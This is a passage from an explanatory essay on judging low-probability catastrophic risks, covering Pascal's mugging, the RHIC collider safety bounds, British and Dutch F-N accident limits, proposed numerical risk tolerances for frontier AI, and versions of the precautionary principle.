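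It is hard to see why a probability should stop mattering just because it falls below a cutoff. The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends the cutoff by arguing that people with limited time cannot measure probabilities exactly, so a reasonable rule has to allow some margin of error around zero. Wilkinson replies that the cutoff would then need a margin of error too, so people could ignore probabilities up to twice the cutoff, then three times, and eventually all of them.

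Tarsney replaces expected value with stochastic dominance, which avoids both a ceiling and a fixed cutoff. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. For example, a two-thirds chance of saving someone dominates a one-half chance of saving the same person. This principle alone can't settle whether to pay the mugger, because paying gives a better chance of an enormous good but a worse chance of a small one.

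Tarsney adds background uncertainty, meaning that nobody knows how much value the rest of the universe contains. Suppose someone can either save one life for certain or take a 1 in a billion chance of saving a vast number. For any target number of good lives in the universe, saving one life makes the difference only if the total would otherwise fall short by exactly one. The long shot makes the difference in a billionth of the cases in which the total would otherwise fall short by any amount. If the chance of falling short by one is 1 in a trillion and the chance of falling short at all is one half, the long shot raises the probability of reaching the target by 500 times as much as saving one life does.

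If the long shot does better for every target, it dominates, and Tarsney's principle requires people to take it. If its odds are only 1 in 10 trillion, saving one life does better for the target in this example, so neither option dominates and people may choose either. The line between ordinary gambles and muggings therefore depends on how uncertain people are about the universe. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that people are uncertain enough that many long shots are required at odds of 1 in a billion, and probably at much longer odds. His principle therefore lets people refuse far fewer gambles than a cutoff of 1 in 100,000 would.

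Wilkinson objects that the verdict shouldn't depend on uncertainty about things nobody can affect. If the uncertainty is all about life in the ancient Indus Valley, a person who rejects fanaticism may have to prefer the long shot now, while knowing that she would stop preferring it if archaeologists told her what happened there, whatever they had found. In practice, Tarsney's principle can also leave much of a list of hazards unranked, because it permits either of two options when neither dominates.

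### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

In 1999, physicists had to assess a risk of this kind before Brookhaven National Laboratory started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might produce a negatively charged "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would fuse with ordinary nuclei and grow until it consumed the planet. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this couldn't happen. They also had evidence from cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions in space. The Moon has survived these collisions for 4.5 billion years, and astronomers do not see stars turning into strange matter at any significant rate.

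Dar and colleagues used evidence from stars to calculate that the probability of a rapid destruction of the Earth during RHIC's planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million, which they called "a safe and stringent upper bound". Busza and colleagues used evidence from the Moon and obtained several bounds, depending on how cautious their assumptions were. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied such bounds by the 6 billion people then alive.

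| Evidence and assumptions | Upper bound on probability, ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon, intermediate | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Stars, main bound | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Moon, least cautious | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |

Kent was sure that no government would have authorized RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He guessed that most people would accept fewer than about ten deaths. He also argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the same expected number of lives, so the main bound did not show that the experiment was acceptably safe. Álvaro de Rújula, who led the panel on the question at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. But some physicists had misjudged what their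 own figures meant. Busza and colleagues at first said that a bound of 1 in 10,000 left a comfortable margin of error, and removed the remark after Kent criticized it.

These figures are upper bounds, not estimates. The evidence was consistent with a probability of zero, and Kent accepted that the probability is exactly zero if current theory is right. So 120 is the maximum number of expected deaths under the main bound. Kent asks whether people would go ahead if they knew that the probability equaled the bound. This test makes sense for deciding whether a bound is reassuring enough without any other argument. It would be a poor way to rank hazards, because a hazard could come first only because nobody had studied it enough to lower its upper bound.

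Kent based his acceptable bound on British nuclear waste policy, which in his summary did not accept a yearly risk above 1 in a million of killing about five people. Killing 6 billion people is roughly a billion times worse, so the acceptable yearly risk should be a billion times smaller, or 1 in 10¹⁵. Kent thought it should be far lower, because people are averse to risk. He then added future generations. If 10 billion people are alive at any time, each lives for a century, and humanity lasts another billion years, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives, which lowers the acceptable risk to well under 1 in 10²² a year. The main bound, spread over ten years, is 2 in a billion a year, about 2 million times too high even for the looser standard of 1 in 10¹⁵.

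One objection Kent discusses is that physics experiments might lead to discoveries that save huge numbers of lives, and that the probability of this, though small, could easily exceed 1 in 10¹⁵. He concedes that this might justify some risk. Such strict standards face a general difficulty, because if probabilities this small matter, equally unlikely benefits matter too. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion a year. The main bound is twice that, so it fails the test. Kent was not persuaded by the test. He wrote that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year would get little sympathy for pointing out how many people die naturally.

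None of this settled what probability is low enough. When CERN built the Large Hadron Collider, critics who feared that it would create a black hole went to court. Johnson (2009) writes in *The Black Hole Case* that problems of jurisdiction had kept every lawsuit from reaching a ruling on the merits.

### Does the problem apply to AI?

Many estimates of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe range from about 0.1% to 50%. Even 0.1% is 50,000 times the main bound for RHIC. It is also far above a cutoff of 1 in 100,000, and above the odds at which Tarsney's principle might excuse someone from acting. A person can therefore refuse to pay the mugger and still rank extinction from AI as the top hazard.

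Some arguments about AI are fanatical, clearly including Bostrom's 2013 calculation, which considers reducing risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. A defender of the ordinary argument can also drift into fanaticism. When a critic such as Gold objects that a 10% estimate has no evidence behind it, the defender may reply that extinction would take priority even at one in a trillion. The defender then gives up the claim that the danger is reasonably likely, which distinguished the argument from Pascal's mugging.

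The problem is more serious for actions. Suppose that a billion-dollar research program would lower the probability of extinction by one percentage point, saving 80 million lives in expectation. A $2,000 donation pays for 1/500,000 of the program. If its effect is proportional, it lowers the probability by 2 in 100 million and saves 160 lives in expectation. Wilkinson imagines that the same $2,000 would certainly save one life if given to a malaria charity. Judged by expected deaths, the research is a far better use of the money, but a donor who funds it will almost certainly save nobody.

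Two in 100 million is also the main bound on the probability of a catastrophe at RHIC. Someone who considers that probability negligible for a collider should explain why a chance of the same size would lead them to donate to AI research. If they instead agree with Kent that it could amount to 120 deaths, they have a reason to take the donation seriously. The cases differ, though, because running a collider imposes a risk on other people while a donation reduces one, and many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one.

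The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such causes to voting. One vote has very little chance of deciding an election, but people don't usually describe voting as giving in to a mugger. The comparison works if each donor's chance of making a difference is small only because there are many donors. If all 500,000 ignored their own contributions because they fell below a cutoff, nobody would fund the program, and humanity would lose the whole percentage point. But votes together are certain to decide an election, while a research program may achieve nothing however many people fund it. If the entire program had only a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, funding it would be much closer to paying the mugger, however many donors it had.

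In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it. Almost any action has some such chance, and could just as well make the future worse. Similarly, work meant to make AI safer might also help companies build dangerous systems sooner. If the $2,000 donation has a 2 in 100 million chance of preventing extinction and a 1.9 in 100 million chance of causing it, the expected benefit falls from 160 lives to 8. If the two probabilities are swapped, the donation leads to an expected loss of 8 lives, and no forecaster could tell which estimates are right.

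## How safety engineers limit rare, large accidents

The engineers who run reactors and chemical plants also have to plan for disasters that will probably never happen. Removing every risk is almost never practical, so they have to decide how much to remove, as Haugen and Rausand put it in *Risk Assessment*. They set a limit on tolerable risk and check each plant against it. They don't have to decide which of two hazards is worse if both fall within the limit.

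### Risk matrices

The simplest tool is the risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. An analyst places each hazard in a cell, and the cell's color gives the rating, usually red, amber or green. Matrices are popular where data is scarce because they require only rough judgments.

According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), Cox has proved that risk matrices can be worse than random at prioritizing hazards. Suppose a matrix counts a hazard as likely if it occurs more than once in 100 years, and as severe if it kills at least 100 people. Hazards that are both likely and severe are red, those that are only one of the two are amber, and the rest are green. An accident that kills 90 people and occurs 0.009 times a year on average is green, while one that kills a single person and occurs 0.02 times a year is amber.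 The green accident causes 0.81 expected deaths a year, about 40 times as many as the amber one. Matrices do worst when the frequent hazards are the mild ones.

Risk matrices lump very different hazards together. If the lowest likelihood band is "less than once in 50 years" and the highest severity band is "more than 1,000 deaths", an infrastructure failure, a pandemic and human extinction can all fall in the same cell.

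### The British and Dutch limits

A risk matrix usually treats each accident separately, so a site with a hundred green hazards can look safe. An F-N curve adds them up by plotting the combined yearly frequency of all accidents that kill N or more people, usually on logarithmic scales. Regulators can draw a limit line on the same graph and check whether the curve stays below it.

In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), classed the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based the figure on a cluster of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament had discussed the danger there, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable.

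One point doesn't determine a line. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a document for inspectors of major chemical sites that HSE has since withdrawn, extends the point with a slope of −1. An accident that kills ten times as many people must then be ten times rarer, and the limit is

F ≤ 0.01/N

where F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people.

The Dutch government chose a steeper line. The decree *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (2004) told authorities to compare each site with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill at least 10 people, 1 in 10 million for at least 100, and 1 in a billion for at least 1,000. This is a risk-averse limit, with a slope of −2:

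F ≤ 0.001/N²

The difference is large even for ordinary industrial accidents. A hypothetical chemical site has three possible accidents, which would kill 10, 100 and 1,000 people and occur 500, 50 and 5 times in a million years, respectively. The table adds up these frequencies and compares the totals with both lines.

| Deaths | Site's frequency, per million years | British limit | Dutch value |
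|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 555 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 or more | 55 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 or more | 5 | 10 | 0.001 |

The site stays within the British limit everywhere, but exceeds the Dutch value by a factor of 5,000 at 1,000 deaths.

Neither country treated its line as an absolute rule. HSE calls its criteria guidelines for people to interpret with common sense. Dutch authorities could approve a site above the line, but they had to justify every approval, even for a site below it. The Netherlands has since changed its approach. LPVL's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing from a Dutch platform of safety specialists, reports that officials and citizens found F-N curves a poor match for how they thought about danger. A Dutch ministry's letter to parliament, *Gezondheid en milieu* (2023), announced that "attention areas" would take effect in January 2024. These are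 zones around a site where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. The 2020 plans based the zones' boundaries only on accidents more likely than 1 in a billion a year, the kind of cutoff Bernoulli proposed for gambles.

### The duty to go below the limit

Engineers may have to reduce a risk further even when it is already within a limit. HSE divides risks into three regions. In the highest, the activity must change or stop unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. In the lowest, the risk is "broadly acceptable", and regulators don't usually require further reductions. In the middle, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

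HSE sets the upper boundary for one person's risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public. The lower boundary is 1 in a million a year for both. HSE admits that the upper boundaries "rarely bite", because most British industries keep risks well below them and because public concern often decides the matter first.

Under ALARP, an operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. In HSE's guidance, preventing one death is worth about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. Suppose an accident that would kill 100 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and a new valve would halve that chance for the plant's remaining 20 years. The valve prevents 0.1 expected deaths, worth £165,000. If it costs £200,000, the operator can't reject it merely because the cost exceeds the benefit. The guidance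 mentions a suggested ceiling of ten times the benefit for risks near the top of the tolerable region, where the operator might have to spend up to £1.65 million.

This calculation multiplies probability by deaths, as catastrophic-risk researchers do. HSE describes decisions in the top region as mainly about fairness to the people exposed, and decisions in the lower two as mainly about weighing costs and benefits. Engineers' approach therefore differs most from expected-value reasoning at the limit, and much less below it.

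### The four hazards against both lines

Engineers can also use a limit line to rank systems. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, measure how far a system exceeds a line by dividing its actual frequency by the permitted frequency at each number of deaths and taking the largest ratio. For a hazard that kills N people each time it occurs and has a yearly frequency f, the ratio is fN/0.01 on the British line and fN²/0.001 on the Dutch one.

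| Hazard | Times over the British line | Times over the Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| A: faulty advice | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| B: infrastructure failure | 10,000 | 1 billion |
| C: AI-aided pandemic | 1 million | 1,000 trillion |
| D: extinction | 800,000 | 64,000 trillion |

The British slope ranks the hazards C, D, A, B, the same order as expected deaths. The Dutch slope ranks them D, C, B, A. The constants 0.01 and 0.001 each divide every hazard by the same amount, so the order depends only on the slope, which plays the same role as the severity exponent.

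The slope of −2 in the engineering standard expresses a judgment about how much worse one large accident is than many small ones, and no measurement of chemical plants could show that it is correct. A derivation from TU Delft shows where the judgment enters. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defenses proposed a national limit on the sum of the expected number of deaths a year and a multiple of the standard deviation, which measures how much the toll varies from year to year. For chemical sites, the proposal matches the official line if the country has 1,000 independent sites, the multiple is three, and the national limit is three deaths a year.

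If each site has a small yearly probability f of an accident that kills N people, the standard deviation of the national toll is about N√(1,000f). For rare accidents this is far larger than the expected toll, so the limit becomes roughly

3N√(1,000f) ≤ 3

which rearranges to f ≤ 0.001/N², the Dutch line. Without the standard deviation, the limit would be 1,000fN ≤ 3, or f ≤ 0.003/N, with a slope of −1. The steeper slope comes entirely from the decision to penalize variation as well as expected deaths.

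These lines were meant for accidents far smaller than extinction. HSE says its criterion may not be valid even for burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums, and the Dutch decree's figures stopped at 1,000 deaths. Both lines also apply to a single site, while the four hazards come from a whole technology. If extended anyway, the British line would allow extinction a frequency of at most 1 in 800 billion a year, and the Dutch line about 1 in 6 × 10²². The Dutch figure is close to Kent's limit for particle colliders, but Kent had to count a billion years of future generations to reach his.

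HSE's limits on individual risk give a very different result, much like the philosophers' comparison of individual claims. D's risk of 1 in a million a year is at the edge of "broadly acceptable", while faulty advice is at the edge of intolerable if its 500 deaths all fall among 5 million patients. But at Hubinger's estimate, the risk of extinction is about 100 times HSE's limit for the public.

### Why large accidents might count for more

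One reason to prefer the steeper slope is that a large accident disrupts society as well as killing people. LPVL describes group risk, the Dutch measure of accidents with many deaths, as a measure of this social disruption. Hospitals and employers that can cope with deaths spread across a country over a year may not cope with the same number in one town on one afternoon.

Major accidents can also damage public trust. HSE lists public outcry, political reaction and loss of confidence in the regulator among the effects that are hard to quantify. A disaster at one plant can force safe plants elsewhere to shut down, and people may stop believing official assurances about unrelated dangers.

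Some losses, such as extinction, also can't be repaired the way a town can be rebuilt after an explosion. HSE says that the fear of irreversibly affecting future generations might deserve its own weight, but that there are no generally agreed values for such weights.

The first two reasons support giving extra weight to the infrastructure failure and the pandemic, because survivors would have to live with the disruption and the distrust. They give little support for adding weight to extinction, which leaves no survivors. Someone who squares the death toll and extends the Dutch line to 8 billion deaths therefore needs a reason that still applies when everyone is dead, such as irreversibility.

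An analyst could also count these further harms directly instead of squaring the deaths. If a disaster that kills 1,000 people also causes a recession, the analyst can add the harm from the recession separately. Disruption may not grow with the square of the death toll, or even keep growing faster than the toll. Squared weighting is only one option even among safety regulators. HSE notes in its guidance that research had cast doubt on explicit mathematical weighting against large accidents, and it tells inspectors to prefer the expected number of deaths.

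### Inconsistent limits

*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues against limit lines of any slope because they can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions.

The unreasonable conclusions arise because a system fails if its curve crosses the line anywhere, regardless of the rest of the curve. Suppose the line is F ≤ 1/N, which is loose but easy to calculate with. Plant X has one possible accident, which kills 100 people and has a frequency of 0.011 a year. This is above the limit of 0.01, so X fails. Plant Y can have accidents of every size up to 100 deaths, and its curve touches the line at each size without crossing it, so Y passes. The regulator would therefore close X, even though it causes 1.1 expected deaths a year and Y causes about 5.2.

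Evans and Høj show the inconsistency with the same line. One system has an accident that kills 10 people once every 10 years on average, and another has one that kills 100 people once every 100 years. Each is exactly at the limit, so if a regulator assesses both together and doubles the limit to allow for two systems, the pair should also be exactly at the limit. Instead, its accident frequency is at most 55% of the permitted frequency, so the pair appears to be well within the limit.

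If the regulator treats the pair as one site and keeps the same limit, the ratio is 1.1 and the site fails. An owner could then make it pass by splitting it into two companies, without changing any equipment. HSE makes this harder by defining what counts as one industrial activity, but AI has no such definition yet. A regulator could apply a limit to each model, each company or the whole industry, and the same systems might pass under one choice and fail under another.

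Evans and Verlander would replace the lines with a rule to minimize expected disutility, or the average harm from accidents. Harm adds up across plants, so combining or splitting them doesn't change the total. The rule doesn't specify how much weight to give each accident. Someone who thinks large accidents deserve extra weight can still treat harm as proportional to the square of the deaths, but must state that assumption.

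### Safety without probabilities

Many engineering decisions involve no probability. An engineer who expects a bridge to carry 100 tonnes may design it for 200 without estimating how often anyone will overload it. A design team may also adopt a rule such as "no single failure shall cause loss of life", which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives as an example of a safety goal. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), safety in nuclear power and aviation is based on requirements of this kind, which make a plant or aircraft able to withstand specific scenarios. Engineers also use probabilistic analysis, partly to find dangerous interactions that the scenarios leave out.

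Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that many accidents in complex systems happen without any part breaking, so failure rates for the parts can't predict them. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999, with the landing legs, a sensor and the software all working as designed. The legs jolted the sensor when they unfolded, and the software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 meters above the ground.

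Her method, system-theoretic process analysis, starts with the losses that people want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Analysts then map who or what controls each part of the system, and what information each controller receives. For an AI agent that balances a power grid, the map would include the agent, the switches it operates, the human staff who supervise it, and their managers and regulators. For every command, analysts ask whether harm could follow if the controller

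- fails to give it,
- gives it when it shouldn't,
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
- stops it too soon or continues it too long.

Safety engineers might find that an AI agent managing a power grid could cut power to a hospital because its grid data is ten minutes old. They could address this by requiring fresh data and human approval before the agent disconnects certain buildings, and they wouldn't need to estimate how often the mistake would occur.

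This approach suits AI better than failure rates do, since an AI system can cause harm while doing exactly what its training rewarded. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise trace paths to an AI catastrophe without scoring how often each step would occur or how easily people would detect it. An analysis without probabilities can show which safeguards are missing in each case, but not whether preventing extinction deserves more money than preventing faulty medical advice. An organization that can't afford every safeguard still has to choose which ones to fund.

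### Numerical limits for AI

Several researchers want AI companies to adopt limits like those in other dangerous industries. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each developer first state a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability multiplied by a severity over some period. The developer then translates this tolerance into measurements of the model's dangerous abilities, such as its success at hacking tasks, and of how well the safeguards work.

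The risk tolerance determines how strong a model's safeguards must be. Suppose experts estimate that a model without safeguards would have a 40% chance per year of enabling a damaging cyberattack, and the tolerance is 10%. The safeguards must then cut that chance by at least three-quarters. A more capable model would need stronger safeguards to meet the same tolerance. Campos and colleagues observe that few safeguards exist against the gravest dangers, so a developer may have to limit the model's abilities instead.

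One example of a tolerance is a yearly chance of no more than 10% that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. This shows the form a limit could take, but it would be loose in practice. At 10% a year, the chance of at least one such event in a decade is about 65%. In aviation, by contrast, the US regulator's limit for a catastrophic failure is one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

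Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that explicitly set a tolerance of this kind. Companies mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before stronger safeguards apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework a score of 7% for setting a risk tolerance. A model reaches that framework's weapons threshold if it would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The threshold doesn't include how likely anyone is to use that ability or how many people might die. Two models could reach it and pose very different risks if one is available to millions of people and the other to a few vetted laboratories.

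A numerical limit on AI failures would also be hard to verify. Engineers can support claims about one-in-a-billion failures by combining the failure rates of separate parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* points out that AI systems don't consist of components that engineers can evaluate independently. A second AI model that monitors the first may have learned from similar data and miss the same attack. Multiplying their failure rates would then make the pair look much safer than it is.

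Aviation's figure doesn't transfer directly either, because it is set per flight hour. If the limit were instead one catastrophic failure per billion conversations, a chatbot that holds a billion conversations a day could have one every day and still comply.

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerable level of risk through a democratic process, and that until they do, companies should publish their own tolerances and consult the public. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has yet set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI. The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues doesn't provide one either, because it uses its 10% chance of catastrophe only as a reference level for comparing risks. *Bounding the Black Box* calls for public deliberation, and notes that AI is entering work such as emergency response and urgent medical triage, where people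 used to rely on instinct and never agreed on a tolerable rate of error. British ministers could base their limit on a risk at Canvey Island that they had already decided to tolerate. For much of what AI now does, regulators have neither an earlier decision like that nor an accident record they could use to set a limit.

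## Weak and strong forms of the precautionary principle

Regulators can't check a hazard against a limit line if nobody can estimate how often it will cause an accident. Asbestos once posed this kind of problem. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, officials disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time scientists established the link, it was often too late to prevent severe harm. Supporters of the precautionary principle want governments to act before the evidence is complete.

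The precautionary principle shaped West German environmental policy in the mid-1970s. The legal scholar Sunstein (2003) reports in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that versions of it appear in at least fourteen international documents, and these versions require very different things.

### The Rio and Wingspread wordings

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

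In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin, and agreed on a more demanding statement. Under its text, reproduced in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), when an activity raises "threats of harm to human health or the environment", people should take precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The statement also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, "rather than the public".

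Suppose a factory wants to use a solvent that might kill fish downstream, though nobody has shown that it does. Under the Rio wording, a minister can't justify not requiring a filter by saying that she is waiting for proof, but she can still say that the filter costs too much. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that a person who takes no precautions complies fully with this wording, as long as they don't use scientific uncertainty as the excuse, which is why philosophers call it weak. Under the Wingspread wording, the minister must make sure that someone takes precautions, even if the fish would soon recover, and the factory must supply evidence that the solvent is safe.

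How much the factory has to prove matters a great deal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets the burden as proof up to some threshold, which could be quite modest. Brent Blackwelder, president of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, asked for far more in testimony to the US Senate that Sunstein quotes. He wanted to prevent activities that risk significant damage "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur", which few experiments could ever show.

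### Manson's three parts

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version of the principle has three parts: the damage that triggers it, the evidence it requires, and the remedy that follows. The table applies his scheme to the two wordings above and to a third that Sunstein also quotes, a declaration from a 1990s conference called European Seas at Risk.

| Version | Damage | Evidence | Remedy |
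|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full certainty is enough | Don't use uncertainty to delay cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causal links may be unproven | Take precautions; the proponent bears the burden of proof |
| Seas at Risk | A sufficiently serious worst case | A small doubt about safety is enough | Stop the activity |

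"Weak" and "strong" are only rough descriptions, because the three parts can vary separately. One rule might ban a chemical only if good evidence links it to mass deaths, while another might require a warning label on anything that could cause a rash. A ban is a harsher remedy than a label, but the labeling rule applies far more often, so it is hard to call either rule stronger. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) similarly argues that no single scale of strength can rank the precautions that navigators take.

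Manson used his scheme to build the "catastrophe principle", a version of the precautionary principle under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe justifies a precaution. It has the same flaw as Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God to avoid any chance of eternal punishment. Critics of the wager reply that God might instead punish people who believe for that reason. Similarly, a ban on genetically modified crops might prevent an ecological disaster, but it might also cause a famine.

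Requiring more evidence excludes far-fetched cases. But Turner and Hartzell note that if the standard of evidence is too high, the principle no longer applies where the science is uncertain, which is where its supporters wanted to use it.

### Trivial or self-defeating?

The best-known criticism of the precautionary principle is that its weak form is true but trivial, and its strong form contradicts itself because precautions carry risks too.

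Sunstein calls the weak form a "truism", because people buy smoke alarms and wear seat belts without proof they will need them. He accepts that it has some use against people who demand certainty. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps against global warming until it was sure the problem was real.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Steel defends the weak form as a constraint on how governments make decisions. An agency that acts only when a cost-benefit analysis justifies a measure will do nothing if nobody can supply the probabilities the analysis needs. The weak form rules out relying on this procedure alone, so it is more than a truism, but it doesn't determine which measure the agency should adopt.

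Sunstein uses examples to argue against the strong form. In 2001 the US government was considering whether to cut the legal limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The lower limit would cost over $200 million a year and save between 5 and 112 lives, or roughly $1.8 million to $40 million per life. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency warned that the expense could close local water companies, and that their customers would then dig wells containing even more arsenic. The strong form therefore counts against the seemingly cautious lower limit as well as the old one.

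Many other decisions have this structure. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Long trials protect patients from dangerous drugs but delay effective ones. Some substitutes for asbestos may also cause cancer.

Sunstein thinks the strong form seems to give guidance only because people look at one risk at a time. They notice losses more than missed gains, worry about dangers that come easily to mind, and tend to assume that nature is safe. For example, newspapers are more likely to report on a patient harmed by a new drug than on one who dies waiting for its approval.

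Defenders reply that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. The limit to severe dangers answers the objection that every trivial risk would trigger the principle. But as Steel points out, a threshold for evidence doesn't help if the precaution's own risks also meet it. For example, there is good evidence that a nuclear accident and the warming caused by coal are both serious possibilities.

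Some philosophers answer that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so a government should worry more about the harm a new technology does than about the benefits people lose without it. Steel rejects this too, because a government that imposes a ban is also acting and would cause any harm the ban does.

### Maximin

Several philosophers have tried to make the principle precise with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Suppose a country must decide whether to approve a new insecticide for use against malaria, which will otherwise kill 3,000 people a year. If the insecticide is harmless to humans, it will prevent all of these deaths and cause none. If it is toxic, it will still prevent the malaria deaths but poison 5,000 other people. Scientists estimate a 10% chance that it is toxic.

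| Option | Deaths if harmless | Deaths if toxic | Worst case | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Ban | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Approval leads to far fewer expected deaths, and would still lead to fewer at any probability of toxicity below 60%. Maximin favors the ban because its worst case is 3,000 deaths, compared with 5,000 for approval. The rule ignores probabilities, so it would favor the ban even if the chance of toxicity were one in a million.

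Other writers base precaution on minimax regret, a rule that compares each choice with the best choice in hindsight. Approving a toxic insecticide would cause 2,000 more deaths than banning it, while banning a harmless one would cause 3,000 more deaths than approving it. The largest possible regret is smaller with approval, so minimax regret favors it. Steel argues that the precautionary principle can't be identical to both rules if they conflict.

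### Narrower principles

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner keeps maximin but restricts it. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), he draws on John Rawls, the political philosopher, for four conditions:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities of the outcomes reliably.
- The people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
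- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The insecticide fails the second condition, since nobody should be indifferent to saving 3,000 lives. A better case for maximin is a refrigerant that has an unknown probability of destroying the ozone layer, when a safe substitute costs slightly more. If the refrigerant turns out to be harmless, a country that switched has lost only a little money.

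But almost any sensible rule would lead to choosing the substitute. Someone who maximizes expected value would choose it unless the probability of destroying the ozone layer were extremely low. Steel concludes that Gardiner's version avoids contradiction but is arguably trivial, because it gives little help once precautions become expensive. Gardiner thinks it does cover climate change, and that opponents of action are really disputing whether the conditions hold. That may be right, but someone who believes that cutting emissions would keep millions in poverty has good reason to deny the second condition.

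Steel's own proposal, meant for harder cases, requires precautions to be proportionate, which means passing two tests. Under the consistency test, a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Under the efficiency test, a government should choose the least costly precaution that passes the first test. A government first chooses a safety target, then adopts the lowest standard of evidence at which the principle doesn't contradict itself.

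Suppose a government wants to avoid catastrophe and is considering a carbon tax as a precaution. Severe warming could seriously harm many millions of people. Steel cites estimates that an effective tax would reduce global output by 1% to 3.5% by 2050, which he doesn't regard as a catastrophe. But if any imaginable catastrophe counted, someone could object that the tax might cause a depression, and the depression a war. The standard of evidence therefore has to be high enough to exclude this scenario but low enough to admit severe warming. If the evidence for both dangers were equally good, no standard could exclude one and admit the other, and the government would need to find another precaution.

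A reviewer of Steel's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that words such as "catastrophic" are too vague for this purpose, and asks how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. The vagueness matters because Steel uses the principle to support a carbon tax, but the same principle leads to a contradiction for anyone who considers a 3.5% loss of global output catastrophic.

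Sunstein (2006) later proposed his own principle in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, arguing that it makes sense to take precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons: people sometimes underestimate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and sometimes nobody knows the probabilities at all. The first two are reasons to apply expected value more carefully, so only the third calls for a different rule. Precautions can still conflict when the principle is limited to catastrophes, since nuclear power and coal could each lead to one.

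### How precaution differs from risk aversion

Precaution is a response to incomplete evidence, whereas risk aversion is a willingness to accept a worse average result to avoid a very bad one. Sunstein illustrates risk aversion with a choice between losing $20 for certain and taking a 1% chance of losing $1,980. The gamble costs $19.80 on average, slightly less than $20, but most people would choose the certain loss. They know the exact probabilities, so their choice is not a response to scientific uncertainty. The squared weighting in the Dutch accident limits is risk-averse in the same way.

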